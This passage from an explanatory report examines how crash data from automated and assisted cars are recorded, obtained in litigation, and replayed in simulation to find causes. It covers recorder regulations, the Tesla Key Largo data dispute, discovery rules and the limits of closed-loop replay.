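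The recorder must currently cover five seconds at two samples per second. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten samples per second, relying on a study it had commissioned from Virginia Tech. The study found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. The longer recording was due in new cars from September 2027, but NHTSA postponed it in *Event Data Recorders* (2026) after manufacturers objected. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new cars must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

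In the invented crash, the recorder might save nothing. The trigger is a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the deployment of an airbag or similar restraint, and a pedestrian is too light to cause either. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the pedestrian 70 kg, hitting her at 33 km/h slows the car by roughly 33 × 70/1,870, or 1.2 km/h. Hard braking during those 150 milliseconds takes off about another 4 km/h, leaving the total below 8 km/h. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety raised this problem with NHTSA and suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of its rule.

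Even if the recorder saved the event, its samples would be half a second apart, so the start of braking would be uncertain by half a second, or 7 metres of travel at 14 metres per second. Ten samples per second would narrow this to a tenth of a second, or 1.4 metres. But Part 563 also allows a large error in the time of each sample relative to the impact, so a sample labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The recorder also does not capture when the pedestrian stepped out, so its data alone cannot show that the braking was late.

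The equivalent international rule is UN Regulation 160, which has applied to all new cars and vans in Europe since July 2024. NHTSA counts 23 compulsory pre-crash items in it, and the minimum recording is still five seconds at two samples per second. The regulation has two advantages for a case like ours. A pop-up bonnet, which some cars have to protect pedestrians, triggers the recorder. And if a fault stopped a sensor or system covered by the rule from working, the recorder must log that failure, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website. This could help an investigator distinguish a hardware failure from a bad decision by the software.

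### Recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. This recorder makes a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The software version must also be identifiable. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, compares these recorders to an aircraft's black box. Unlike a black box, which stores continuous measurements, they list events timed to the nearest second, so they are mainly useful for establishing whether the driver or the system was driving.

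The entries may be incomplete even on that question. IEEE 1616.1, a voluntary standard from an engineering body, takes the same approach, and *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* criticises it for not describing the system's driving modes. The paper proposes describing them for Levels 1 to 5, because drivers can be confused about what the car is currently doing for them.

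In June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, in two parallel texts, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries in the UN's vehicle-approval system, and had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States. Each country has to put this second text through its own rulemaking before it binds manufacturers, as the law firm Sidley explained before the vote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

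The new rules come closer to what a replay needs. The working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In the invented crash, the car hits the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds after she steps out, so the images would show her stepping out and more than four seconds of driving before that. They would probably settle a dispute about glare or a parked van. It is less certain that the network would respond to them as it did on the road, because images clear enough for an investigator may not match the network's raw input.

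China's compulsory national standard *GB 44497-2024* (2024) has applied to new vehicle models since January 2026. It covers systems at Level 3 and above, including automated parking, and requires a data recorder to collect and store data while the system is active. It also provides for locking records against overwriting or deletion. A companion standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), specifies that vehicles with an automated driving system must have such a recorder.

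These rules all start at Level 3, so they would not have applied to the Tesla in the Key Largo crash, which was running driver assistance.

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to cars. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but Article 2 exempts AI in products under certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval regulations, from most of the Act. The Act instead amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, into account when it writes future vehicle rules. An injured person can't yet rely on Article 12 to argue that a carmaker should have kept a log.

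### Sensor data in California and crash reports to NHTSA

California has a stronger rule for automated cars on public roads. Under section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, a company that wants to deploy them beyond testing must fit a separate mechanism that stores the system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode. The data must be read-only, and the company must preserve them for three years. The rule covers a collision with any vehicle, object or person, so a pedestrian's weight makes no difference. The statute gives little detail on which sensor data the mechanism must store or how often the system must sample them.

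California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that companies must report system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled, and that remote operators must meet standards for qualifications and training. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that from July 2026 police can issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These reports help the regulator supervise a fleet and could lead a claimant to similar incidents, but she couldn't use them to replay her own crash.

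The main federal reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report within five days of learning of such a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and many lesser crashes go into monthly reports.

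The order would therefore cover the invented crash, provided that the automation was on and the company knew about the crash. The company would have to file a form with a short narrative, but it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three parts a claimant would want to read: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative itself. NHTSA also acknowledges on its website that companies have in the past reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

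In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now, but plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can ask for more data when it investigates. It also rejected proposals for independent verification of the reports, partly because verification would delay them. This approach is sensible for a regulator looking for patterns across thousands of crashes, but it leaves the injured person with the company's own summary.

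| Rule | Trigger | What companies must record or report | What a replay would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, in force | Speed change of 8 km/h in 150 ms, or airbag deployment | Speed, throttle and brake for 5 s, twice a second; for 20 s, ten times a second, phased in from 2028 to 2031 | Sensor data, internal messages, software, automation status |
| UN Regulation 160, in force | Similar, plus pop-up bonnets | 23 pre-crash items, for at least 5 s, twice a second | Sensor data, internal messages, software |
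| UN Regulation 157, in force | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | Time-stamped entries and the software version | Sensor data, finer timing, software |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, adopted June 2026 | Defined safety events | Data that include images from 7 s before to 7 s after | A working copy of the software, and possibly the raw images |
| China's GB 44497-2024, in force | Collisions and other events while the system is active | Stored data on the automated system's operation | A working copy of the software |
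| California Vehicle Code 38750, in force | Any collision in autonomous mode | Sensor data from at least 30 s before, kept for three years | Internal messages, software |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force until 2028 | Listed crashes with the automation on in the last 30 s | A written report, within five days or monthly | All the underlying data |

None of these rules entitles a claimant to a working copy of the network. Without one, she can study the event but can't rerun it. The rules also leave a large gap in the data on driver assistance. When NHTSA proposed the longer recording, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US crashes, said that fully understanding crashes that involve driver assistance requires more kinds of pre-crash data. NHTSA agreed that extra items might help but left them for a possible future rule. Even a perfect recorder in the car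 would miss what a remote operator saw on her screen before sending a command.

### The missing data from Key Largo

The best evidence is often data that no law required anyone to collect. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla left the end of Card Sound Road and hit the parked Tahoe. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, misdirected police* (2025) reports that within about three minutes the car packed its sensor video, messages from its internal network and event-recorder data into a single file. It sent the file to Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy. Electrek, a news site on electric cars, draws this account from the trial transcript and is openly hostile to Tesla. But The Spokesman-Review, citing court documents, reports that the data went to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, at 9:14 p.m., and that Tesla's system sent the car a confirmation.

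The claimants did not receive this file for years, and police investigators also asked for it repeatedly, according to Electrek. Tesla said in the lawsuit that it could not find the data, according to a Washington Post story quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). The claimants' lawyers then approached the hacker greentheonly, who was known online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He examined a forensic copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer and within minutes found crash data that the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer, did the forensic recovery for the claimants' case.

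The recovery worked because deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the contents survive until the computer writes something else there. Switching on a damaged computer to look for the data may therefore destroy them, so investigators copy the memory first. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which also draws on The Washington Post, reports that Teslas at the time routinely uploaded their crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. The engineer Philip Koopman described the same practice in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), saying that when a Tesla crashes, "it phones home". He was speaking from similar work on other cases and had no direct knowledge of this one.

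Tesla says it made a mistake. Joel Smith, one of its trial lawyers, told The Washington Post that the company hadn't thought it had the data and then found out that it did. The deletion inside the car fits this explanation, because it was routine and happened before anyone could have considered a lawsuit. It is harder to explain why Tesla took years to find a file on its own servers that it had received within minutes. The automatic upload doesn't show whether the reason was poor record-keeping or something worse.

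The data helped establish what the controller did. The car had detected the Tahoe and had correctly detected that its own path led off the edge of the drivable space, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported at the start of the trial that Tesla denied nearly all the claimants' allegations and said it expected drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual. The records did not show why the emergency brakes never came on, and the claimants' experts would probably have needed to run the software to investigate that.

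### Getting the data through an American court

Our pedestrian also has a harder time getting the data because she does not own the car. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. NHTSA explains that other people generally need that person's consent or an order from a court or government body, with an exception for safety research that does not identify anyone. The Act covers event data recorders, so it does not clearly settle who owns camera video on a manufacturer's server. EU law is stricter in some ways. It requires the recorder's data to be anonymous and allows national authorities to have them only for accident research and analysis.

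Her lawyer should first send the company and the car's owner a letter telling them to preserve the evidence, including the car, its computers, the uploaded files, the remote-operation logs and the exact software version. The letter should go out quickly, because an insurer may scrap the car within weeks, and a robotaxi may be back in service the next day with new software.

Once she has sued, she can use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 34 lets her request documents and electronic data, and also inspect and test physical objects such as the car's computer. If the company refuses, she can ask the judge to compel it. (In the EU she would rely on the disclosure orders described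 earlier.)

She has to know what to ask for, because a request for "all video of the crash" would not cover the network's weights. A request for "the source code" might not either, since the weights are a file of numbers that the code loads. The company may object that a request for every training image is out of proportion to one injury, and it would often be right. That objection is much weaker against a request for the released network, the sensor data from 30 seconds of driving, and the tools to run them together.

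The company will probably also say that the software is a trade secret. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which lets the other side's experts see the material but limits how they can use it. The federal court for the Northern District of California has a model order for patent cases that shows the usual arrangement for source code. Experts read the code on a secured computer in a locked room without internet access. They may not copy it, but they can request limited parts on paper.

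This works reasonably well for code that people can read, but an expert on a learned controller needs to run the network, perhaps thousands of times. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore ask for an order that lets the expert run the software as well as read it, on hardware powerful enough for the tests. As a compromise, the expert could run her tests on the company's machines. The company would need safeguards against copying, and she would need an assurance that its lawyers could not watch which tests she tried and abandoned.

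Rule 37(e) applies in federal court when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Intent is difficult to prove when a computer deletes files automatically.

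The duty to preserve evidence starts when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose a company's servers erase sensor data after 30 days and the pedestrian's lawyer first writes on day 60. The company could say it was following its normal schedule. But if it had reported the crash to NHTSA on day five, the pedestrian could use that report to show that the company knew its car had hit someone and so should probably have expected a claim.

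Rule 37(e) doesn't cover the recovered Key Largo data, because they turned out not to be lost. Other parts of Rule 37 apply when a party has relevant data and fails to produce them. A judge can make that party pay the other side's costs and, if it disobeyed a court order, can treat disputed facts as proved. But a claimant who never learns that a file exists can't complain that it is missing. The Key Largo claimants could pursue the missing data because they had found the server's confirmation in the car.

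### The case against recording more

Privacy is the most common objection. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that 20 seconds of data would capture a lot of driver behaviour unrelated to the cause of a crash. NHTSA replied that recorders hold nothing that identifies a person, and that they overwrite their data unless there is a crash. This is a good answer for speed and braking data, but a weaker one for video, which can show faces, number plates and people's homes. A rule could limit the intrusion by requiring cars to save only a few seconds around a collision. Many cars already send video to their manufacturers, and for those cars a recording rule would mainly change who else can get the data.

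Carmakers also object to the cost. The Alliance estimated the longer recording would cost $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and $5.40 per car, or about $231 million across the industry in the first year. General Motors said each event would need 8,260 bytes instead of about 720, because it records 46 pre-crash items and prefers to sample them all at the same rate. NHTSA accepted that it had underestimated the costs, but replied that the rule covers at most seven items, which need only 1,330 extra bytes per event. A larger capacitor, to power the recorder if the crash cuts off the battery, would add about two cents. According to NHTSA, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the later delay in compliance for similar reasons, noting that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

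Recording the camera images a network receives takes far more memory. An uncompressed colour image of one million pixels is about 3 megabytes. Eight cameras producing ten such images per second would fill 4.8 gigabytes in 20 seconds, over three million times the extra memory NHTSA was arguing about. An airbag unit's reserve power is too small to write that much, so the car would need a separate recorder, which the supplier Bosch recommended to NHTSA for data on automated driving. This seems affordable for a robotaxi, which already carries expensive computers. Cost is a stronger objection for a cheap car with basic driver assistance, where a sensible minimum might be compressed video, the list of detected objects and the commands to the brakes and steering.

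Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason not to record data. A company can store data without publishing them, and a protective order can keep them from competitors when a court needs them. But these orders often prevent one claimant's lawyers from sharing what they found with the next claimant, even though both may have been hit by cars running the same network.

Recorded data also need protection from tampering. A technical society of IEEE warned NHTSA that people could delete a recorder's data through the car's diagnostic port. According to NHTSA's summary, the society proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys while still letting the owner and anyone with legal authority read the data. Access would depend largely on who holds the keys. If only the manufacturer had held them in the Key Largo case, the claimants' forensic copy might have been unreadable.

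## How is a crash replayed, and when can the replay be trusted?

An expert who has the recorded sensor data and a working copy of the software can run the software on that data. She can also let the software drive a simulated car among traffic that either repeats its recorded movements or reacts to the car. She can even rebuild the street from the camera images, so that the software receives realistic pictures from places where the real car never was. She can answer more questions with the more elaborate replays, but they rely on more assumptions.

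### Feeding the recording back to the software

In open-loop replay, the expert loads the archived network with its settings and calibration, feeds it the recorded camera images with their original timing, and records the command that follows each one. The commands do not affect the images that come later. If the brake command is late again and the images are clear, that suggests the fault was in the software.

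Replaying the recorded inputs usually gives the best evidence of what the controller did, because almost nothing is simulated. But it can't show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Suppose the expert swaps in a retrained network that commands full braking after one second. A second later, a real car would have slowed from 14 to 6 metres per second and would be 11 metres from the pedestrian. But the recorded image shows her 7 metres away, because the recorded car had not braked. Once the new network departs from the original drive, the recording no longer matches what the network would have seen, so the expert can rely on its first brake command but not on anything after that.

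Steering errors are also easy to miss in open-loop replay. On a road, a network that steers slightly too far left after every image would drift out of its lane. In replay, the drift never builds up, because each new image was taken from the recorded car's position.

### Driving among recorded traffic

Closed-loop replay removes this problem by letting the commands take effect. The simulator moves the car according to a model of its brakes and tyres, calculates what the sensors would receive at the new position, passes that to the network, and repeats the cycle several times a second. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes one method, which starts with two seconds of recorded data and then lets the software drive for eight seconds.

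In the simplest kind of replay, everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025), a set of driving tests built this way, lists realism and reproducibility among the advantages and says the limitation is that other road users don't react to the tested car. If another car was following the one in the invented crash, and the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the real one did, the recorded follower won't react and may hit it. The follower's recorded path doesn't show how its driver would have responded to earlier braking, because the real car ahead braked later. A company could still present the collision as proof that earlier braking is dangerous.

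There is still a case for recorded traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with recorded traffic, because otherwise the results would mix the controller's performance with the accuracy of the traffic model. A lawyer can make the same argument for using recorded traffic in a crash replay, since the recorded movements actually happened.

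### What reactive traffic changes

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice between recorded and reactive traffic matters. They rebuilt 55 scenes from a public collection of recorded drives and tested four end-to-end driving networks in them, for up to 12 seconds at a time. Each network began each scene from three slightly different states, driving from each one once among recorded traffic and once among reactive traffic. A few runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of runs. A reactive vehicle followed its recorded path and speed until something blocked its way, then braked. The simulator also added vehicles where fewer than five were moving nearby.

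The researchers counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. With recorded traffic, 195 of the 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault. With reactive traffic, only 9 did, a drop of 0.28 per run. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, or by 0.04 per run (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Because that interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish the abstract's claim that recorded traffic under-counts collisions caused by the tested car.

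Of the not-at-fault collisions in recorded traffic, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Typically, the network drove more slowly than the human had, and the recorded car behind ran into it. Nearly two-thirds of all collisions in recorded traffic were therefore mostly a product of the simulation. A simple crash count would have made these networks look about twice as dangerous as they did in the reactive runs.

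This is a good reason not to assign blame from a replay alone. The fault rule is also crude, since it would clear a car that braked for no reason and was hit from behind. Reactive traffic introduces a different bias. Li and colleagues have not checked their simulated traffic against real driving, and in an emergency their cars brake at 9 metres per second squared, harder than the car in the invented crash can. A claimant's expert who used this traffic might make early braking look safer than it is. It would be sensible to run the event with and without reactive traffic and report whether the answer changes.

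Pedestrians are harder to model. For separate tests, Li and colleagues used recorded examples to fit a model of when people step into the road. Nobody stepped out in the 92 recorded moments when a car was less than two seconds away, so in the model nobody steps out that close to a car unless it is yielding. That may be reasonable for everyday traffic, but it would rule out the pedestrian who ran from behind a van half a second ahead of the car. An expert should normally keep the recorded movements of the person who was hit, and justify separately any claim about how she would have reacted to a slowing car.

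### Rebuilding the street from camera images

A simulated car that leaves its recorded path needs new camera images. Older simulators draw them much as a video game would. Newer ones often use Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of soft-edged, coloured 3D blobs. A computer adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded image from each recorded camera position. It can then draw the street from nearby positions.

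*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of image with reality. A network steered a research car along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at 20 km/h and completed all three runs. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The same network completed all three simulated runs with splatted images, but with CARLA's own graphics it failed all three about a fifth of the way along.

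That is a large improvement, but the simulated drives did not follow the real ones closely. The paths differed by 2.22 metres on a measure of the greatest separation between them, and 67% of the simulated positions lay outside the real driving corridor, by about half a metre on average. On a street narrowed by parked cars, half a metre could determine whether a collision occurs. The tool also doesn't yet rebuild moving objects.

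A driving network can also detect pedestrians less reliably in rendered images than in real ones. Li and colleagues tested a network called UniAD on real images and on AETHER's versions of the same views. Its detection score fell slightly for vehicles, from 0.415 to 0.392, but much more for pedestrians, from 0.345 to 0.137. In a replay of the invented crash, the network could therefore miss a pedestrian it would have detected in the real images. Before blaming the network, the expert would have to show that it also missed her in the original recording.

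AETHER includes a warning for images rendered too far from the recorded path. It marks a step as trusted only while the car is within two or three metres sideways of that path, depending on the network, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. 78% of steps passed this test, but only 64% of the at-fault collisions among reactive traffic happened during a trusted step. The warning would not detect the loss of pedestrians, because it compares rendered images with other rendered images.

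Most of the untrusted steps exceeded the heading limit, not the sideways limit. A crash should therefore be easier to replay when the dispute is about braking than when it is about swerving. A car that brakes earlier stays on roughly the same line, and its camera has already recorded the street from points all along that line.

AETHER also passes its rendered images through another network that repairs blur and holes. After the repair, a separate detector found 15% more road users. This helps research but is a problem for evidence, because the repair network fills in plausible detail that the camera may not have captured. If the dispute is about whether anyone could have seen a pedestrian in dark clothing, the images should not be run through a network that could sharpen her outline. Philip Koopman raised the broader worry about AI-built simulation when he asked "Where's the ground truth?"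 in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026).

### The same controller on the road and in simulation

One answer to Koopman is to run the same controller in both places and compare. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. Both controllers passed every run on an easy course, and the modular system also passed every run in an unfamiliar room. The other results were less reassuring:

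| Controller and course | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

One controller that worked on the real track failed in simulation, and two that failed on the real track passed in simulation. The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception because it passed all eight runs, both on the real track and in simulation, when they gave it the true positions of the obstacles. The tests used few runs and a toy-sized car, so the rates may not carry over to real traffic. Still, mixed reality looks promising for crash cases. An expert with access to the same model of car could drive it on a closed track and insert a virtual pedestrian.

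Results also vary between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping controller that failed in two simulators and passed in a third on the same road. *RealEngine* (2025) reports a gap of only about 1% between planning scores from real and simulated sensor data, but the tests were open-loop, so the network's plans did not affect its next inputs. This result gives little reassurance about closed-loop replay, where small differences can build up.

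Companies have published better figures for their own simulators. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a 99.7% realism score for the simulator at Waabi, the self-driving company she runs. Waabi rebuilds a real drive in its simulator, lets the same software release drive it again, and scores how closely the two paths match. Urtasun is right to compare individual drives rather than only overall statistics, since a simulated car and a real one could brake hard equally often for different reasons. But one event can match badly even when the average is high, and all five examples she shows are routine manoeuvres such as changing lanes or taking an exit. For a crash case, the company would need to show similar agreement in near-misses with pedestrians at night.

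Such evidence is scarce. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both how well the simulated sensor data matched real data and how the car behaved.

### Why two runs of the same crash can differ

A replay may end differently the second time even if the scene is unchanged. When Li and colleagues repeated identical AETHER runs, the collision outcome changed in 5% of cases for one network and 6% for another. The problem was more widespread in CARLA. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about a third of the driving scenarios run there could give inconsistent results, according to *Detecting and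 Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

Some of this variation between runs arises because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change how the car drives. If the car is programmed to brake whenever a network's output exceeds 0.1, it will brake in a run where the output is 0.1000001 but not in one where it is 0.0999999.

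Timing can also make runs differ. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists variable computing times, the order in which a computer schedules its tasks, and delays in messages between programs. A camera image that arrives too late for one planning cycle waits for the next. Some neural networks also use randomness on purpose. Valle and colleagues tested a robot controller that turns random noise into actions, so the same instruction and starting position can lead to different movements. To repeat one of its runs exactly, an engineer needs the random numbers it used or the seed that generated them.

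Latency, the delay between an event and the car's response to it, causes a more systematic error. A simulator may pause the world while the network computes, but real traffic keeps moving. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a network on a real vehicle that met a 1.2-second deadline when the researchers counted only its computing time. When they included the delays before and after, the typical total was 1.50 seconds, and every plan missed the deadline.

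Delays like these can make a controller drive much worse. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), added delays of up to 0.1 seconds led to collisions in 0–25% of simulated drives, and a delay of 0.2 seconds led to collisions in 83–100%. *SWIFT* (2026) found a more gradual decline in another system, whose driving score fell from about 76 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50 at 0.5 seconds and 11 at 1 second. The longer delays also made that system decide less often, which probably accounts for some of the decline. A replay that leaves out the car's real latency could therefore fail to show that the controller was too slow on the road.

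Fixing seeds and forcing tasks to run in a set order can remove much of the randomness. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA gave varying results from identical starting conditions, but notes that some commercial simulators are claimed to be fully deterministic. Removing randomness makes a replay repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. If the timing on the road was partly random, the expert should also replay the event with a realistic range of timings.

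### Rebuilding a crash from an official report

A claimant who can't get the sensor data may have to start from the official report. Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) automated reconstruction from such reports for two-vehicle crashes in *TRACE*. They took 100 random reports from an NHTSA database, which draws on police reports. Their software downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, converts it for the CARLA simulator, and sends two simulated vehicles to the reported crash site.

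The software rebuilt 52 of the 100 crashes. It rejected 17 because it can't handle overpasses or tunnels, 10 because information was missing, and 8 because the reported location was inconsistent. In the other 13, the simulated vehicles did not collide.

These reports can contain 1,000 to 1,500 data fields, but they lack precise information about where the vehicles were and how they moved before impact, and they may omit last-second swerves. Salsabil and Elbaum had a large language model infer the starting positions and automatically checked that each vehicle began on a road and faced the right way. Because the software uses the reported crash site as each vehicle's destination, a simulated collision there is weak evidence that the vehicles really approached as simulated.

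Salsabil and Elbaum built this collection for testing many controllers on realistic road layouts, and it is useful for that. It can't show what a particular controller did, because the reports don't contain that controller's inputs. Filling the gaps with generated traffic is risky. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* that in crashes generated by two earlier methods, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the collision, while in real crashes drivers tend to brake.

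Video from a bystander's car would be a better starting point. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam footage of road works into closed-loop simulations by adding a map, a simulator interface and reactive vehicles. In the invented crash, such footage might establish where the pedestrian was and when she stepped out, but it would not reproduce the images the network received.

### Checks before any what-if run

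Before the expert changes anything in the scene, she should make sure that the unchanged replay is sound.

The archived software should first reproduce its logged outputs. The expert runs the open-loop replay and compares the detections and commands with the log, using a tolerance she set beforehand. If the log shows the first brake command at 2.0 seconds and her rerun shows it at 1.2 seconds, she can't yet blame the network. She may have the wrong version or calibration, or the car's computer may have been overloaded and dropped images that her faster machine processed on time. Such an overload could also be a defect, but retraining the network would not necessarily fix it.

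The closed-loop simulation should then reproduce the real collision. Salsabil and Elbaum accepted a match if the simulated crash was within 5 metres of the reported place, each point of impact was within two clock-face hours of the reported one, and the vehicles were turning or going straight as reported. Those limits suit a collection of test scenes but are far too loose for a lawsuit. In the invented crash, 5.6 metres is the difference between stopping in time and hitting the pedestrian at 33 km/h.

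Matching the impact speed is not enough either. A car that started braking after 1.8 seconds, with weak brakes that slowed it at only 5.7 metres per second squared, would also hit the pedestrian at 33 km/h, less than a tenth of a second later than the car in the original example. An expert who adjusted the simulation until the impact speed matched could therefore mistake weak brakes for a network that braked late. She should also match the speed record, the time of each command and the car's position along the way, preferably including some data she did not use to set up the simulation.

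Finally, the result should still hold when the expert slightly changes the inputs she is unsure about. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres per second, and the clocks on the camera and the brake log may disagree by a tenth of a second. The car travels 2.7 metres in that time, so the point where braking began is uncertain by that distance. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 45 metres to stop. If the expert's best estimate is that braking began 42.5 metres from a stationary obstacle, the simulated car hits it at 14 miles per hour. If braking began a tenth of a second earlier, the car stops just short, and if it began a tenth of a second later, the car hits the obstacle at 20 miles per hour. A what-if run that moves the braking by only a tenth of a second would therefore prove very little here.

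Other conclusions are more robust. In the invented crash, a controller that brakes after one second has 21 metres in which to stop. It needs 12.25 metres at the assumed deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and 19.6 metres if a wet road allows only 5. The expert can say with some confidence that it would have avoided the collision. A controller that brakes after 1.6 seconds has only 12.6 metres. If the road allows only 7 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h, so the expert could claim only that it would have slowed the impact or perhaps prevented it.

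## How do counterfactual tests find the cause?

Once the unchanged replay reproduces the crash, the expert can change one thing and run it again. She might make the network brake a second earlier, or give the planner the pedestrian's true position. If the collision no longer happens, she has found a cause of the crash, in one common sense of the word. This doesn't prove there was a defect, because many harmless things are also causes in that sense.

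### The but-for test in symbols

Describe the crash by a set of variables, such as the time of the brake command, the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, together with the rules that connect them. Let Y be 1 if the car injures the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. In the real event, some variable X had the value x, and Y was 1. In a counterfactual test, the expert forces X to take another value, x′, and lets the rules work out what follows. Write the new outcome as Y(X ← x′). Then X = x was a but-for cause of the injury if, for some x′,

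Y(X ← x) = 1 and Y(X ← x′) = 0.

The expert changes only X by hand, but anything that depends on X can change as a result. If she makes the brakes come on earlier, the car's later speed and position will differ too. She must not also dry the road or move the pedestrian.

Forcing a factor to change in a replay is different from comparing events in which it happened to differ. The software may have braked earlier for other pedestrians because it was daylight, so comparing the crash with those events would not separate the effect of earlier braking from the effect of the light. A replay can make the car brake earlier while keeping the light the same.

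The words "for some x′" allow any value that avoids the crash, even one that makes the car brake before the pedestrian steps out. The expert should therefore state which value she chose and why a proper controller would have produced it.

### When two causes compete

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm, as with the two gunshot wounds described earlier. If the network never commands the brakes and the brakes are also broken, neither fault passes the test.

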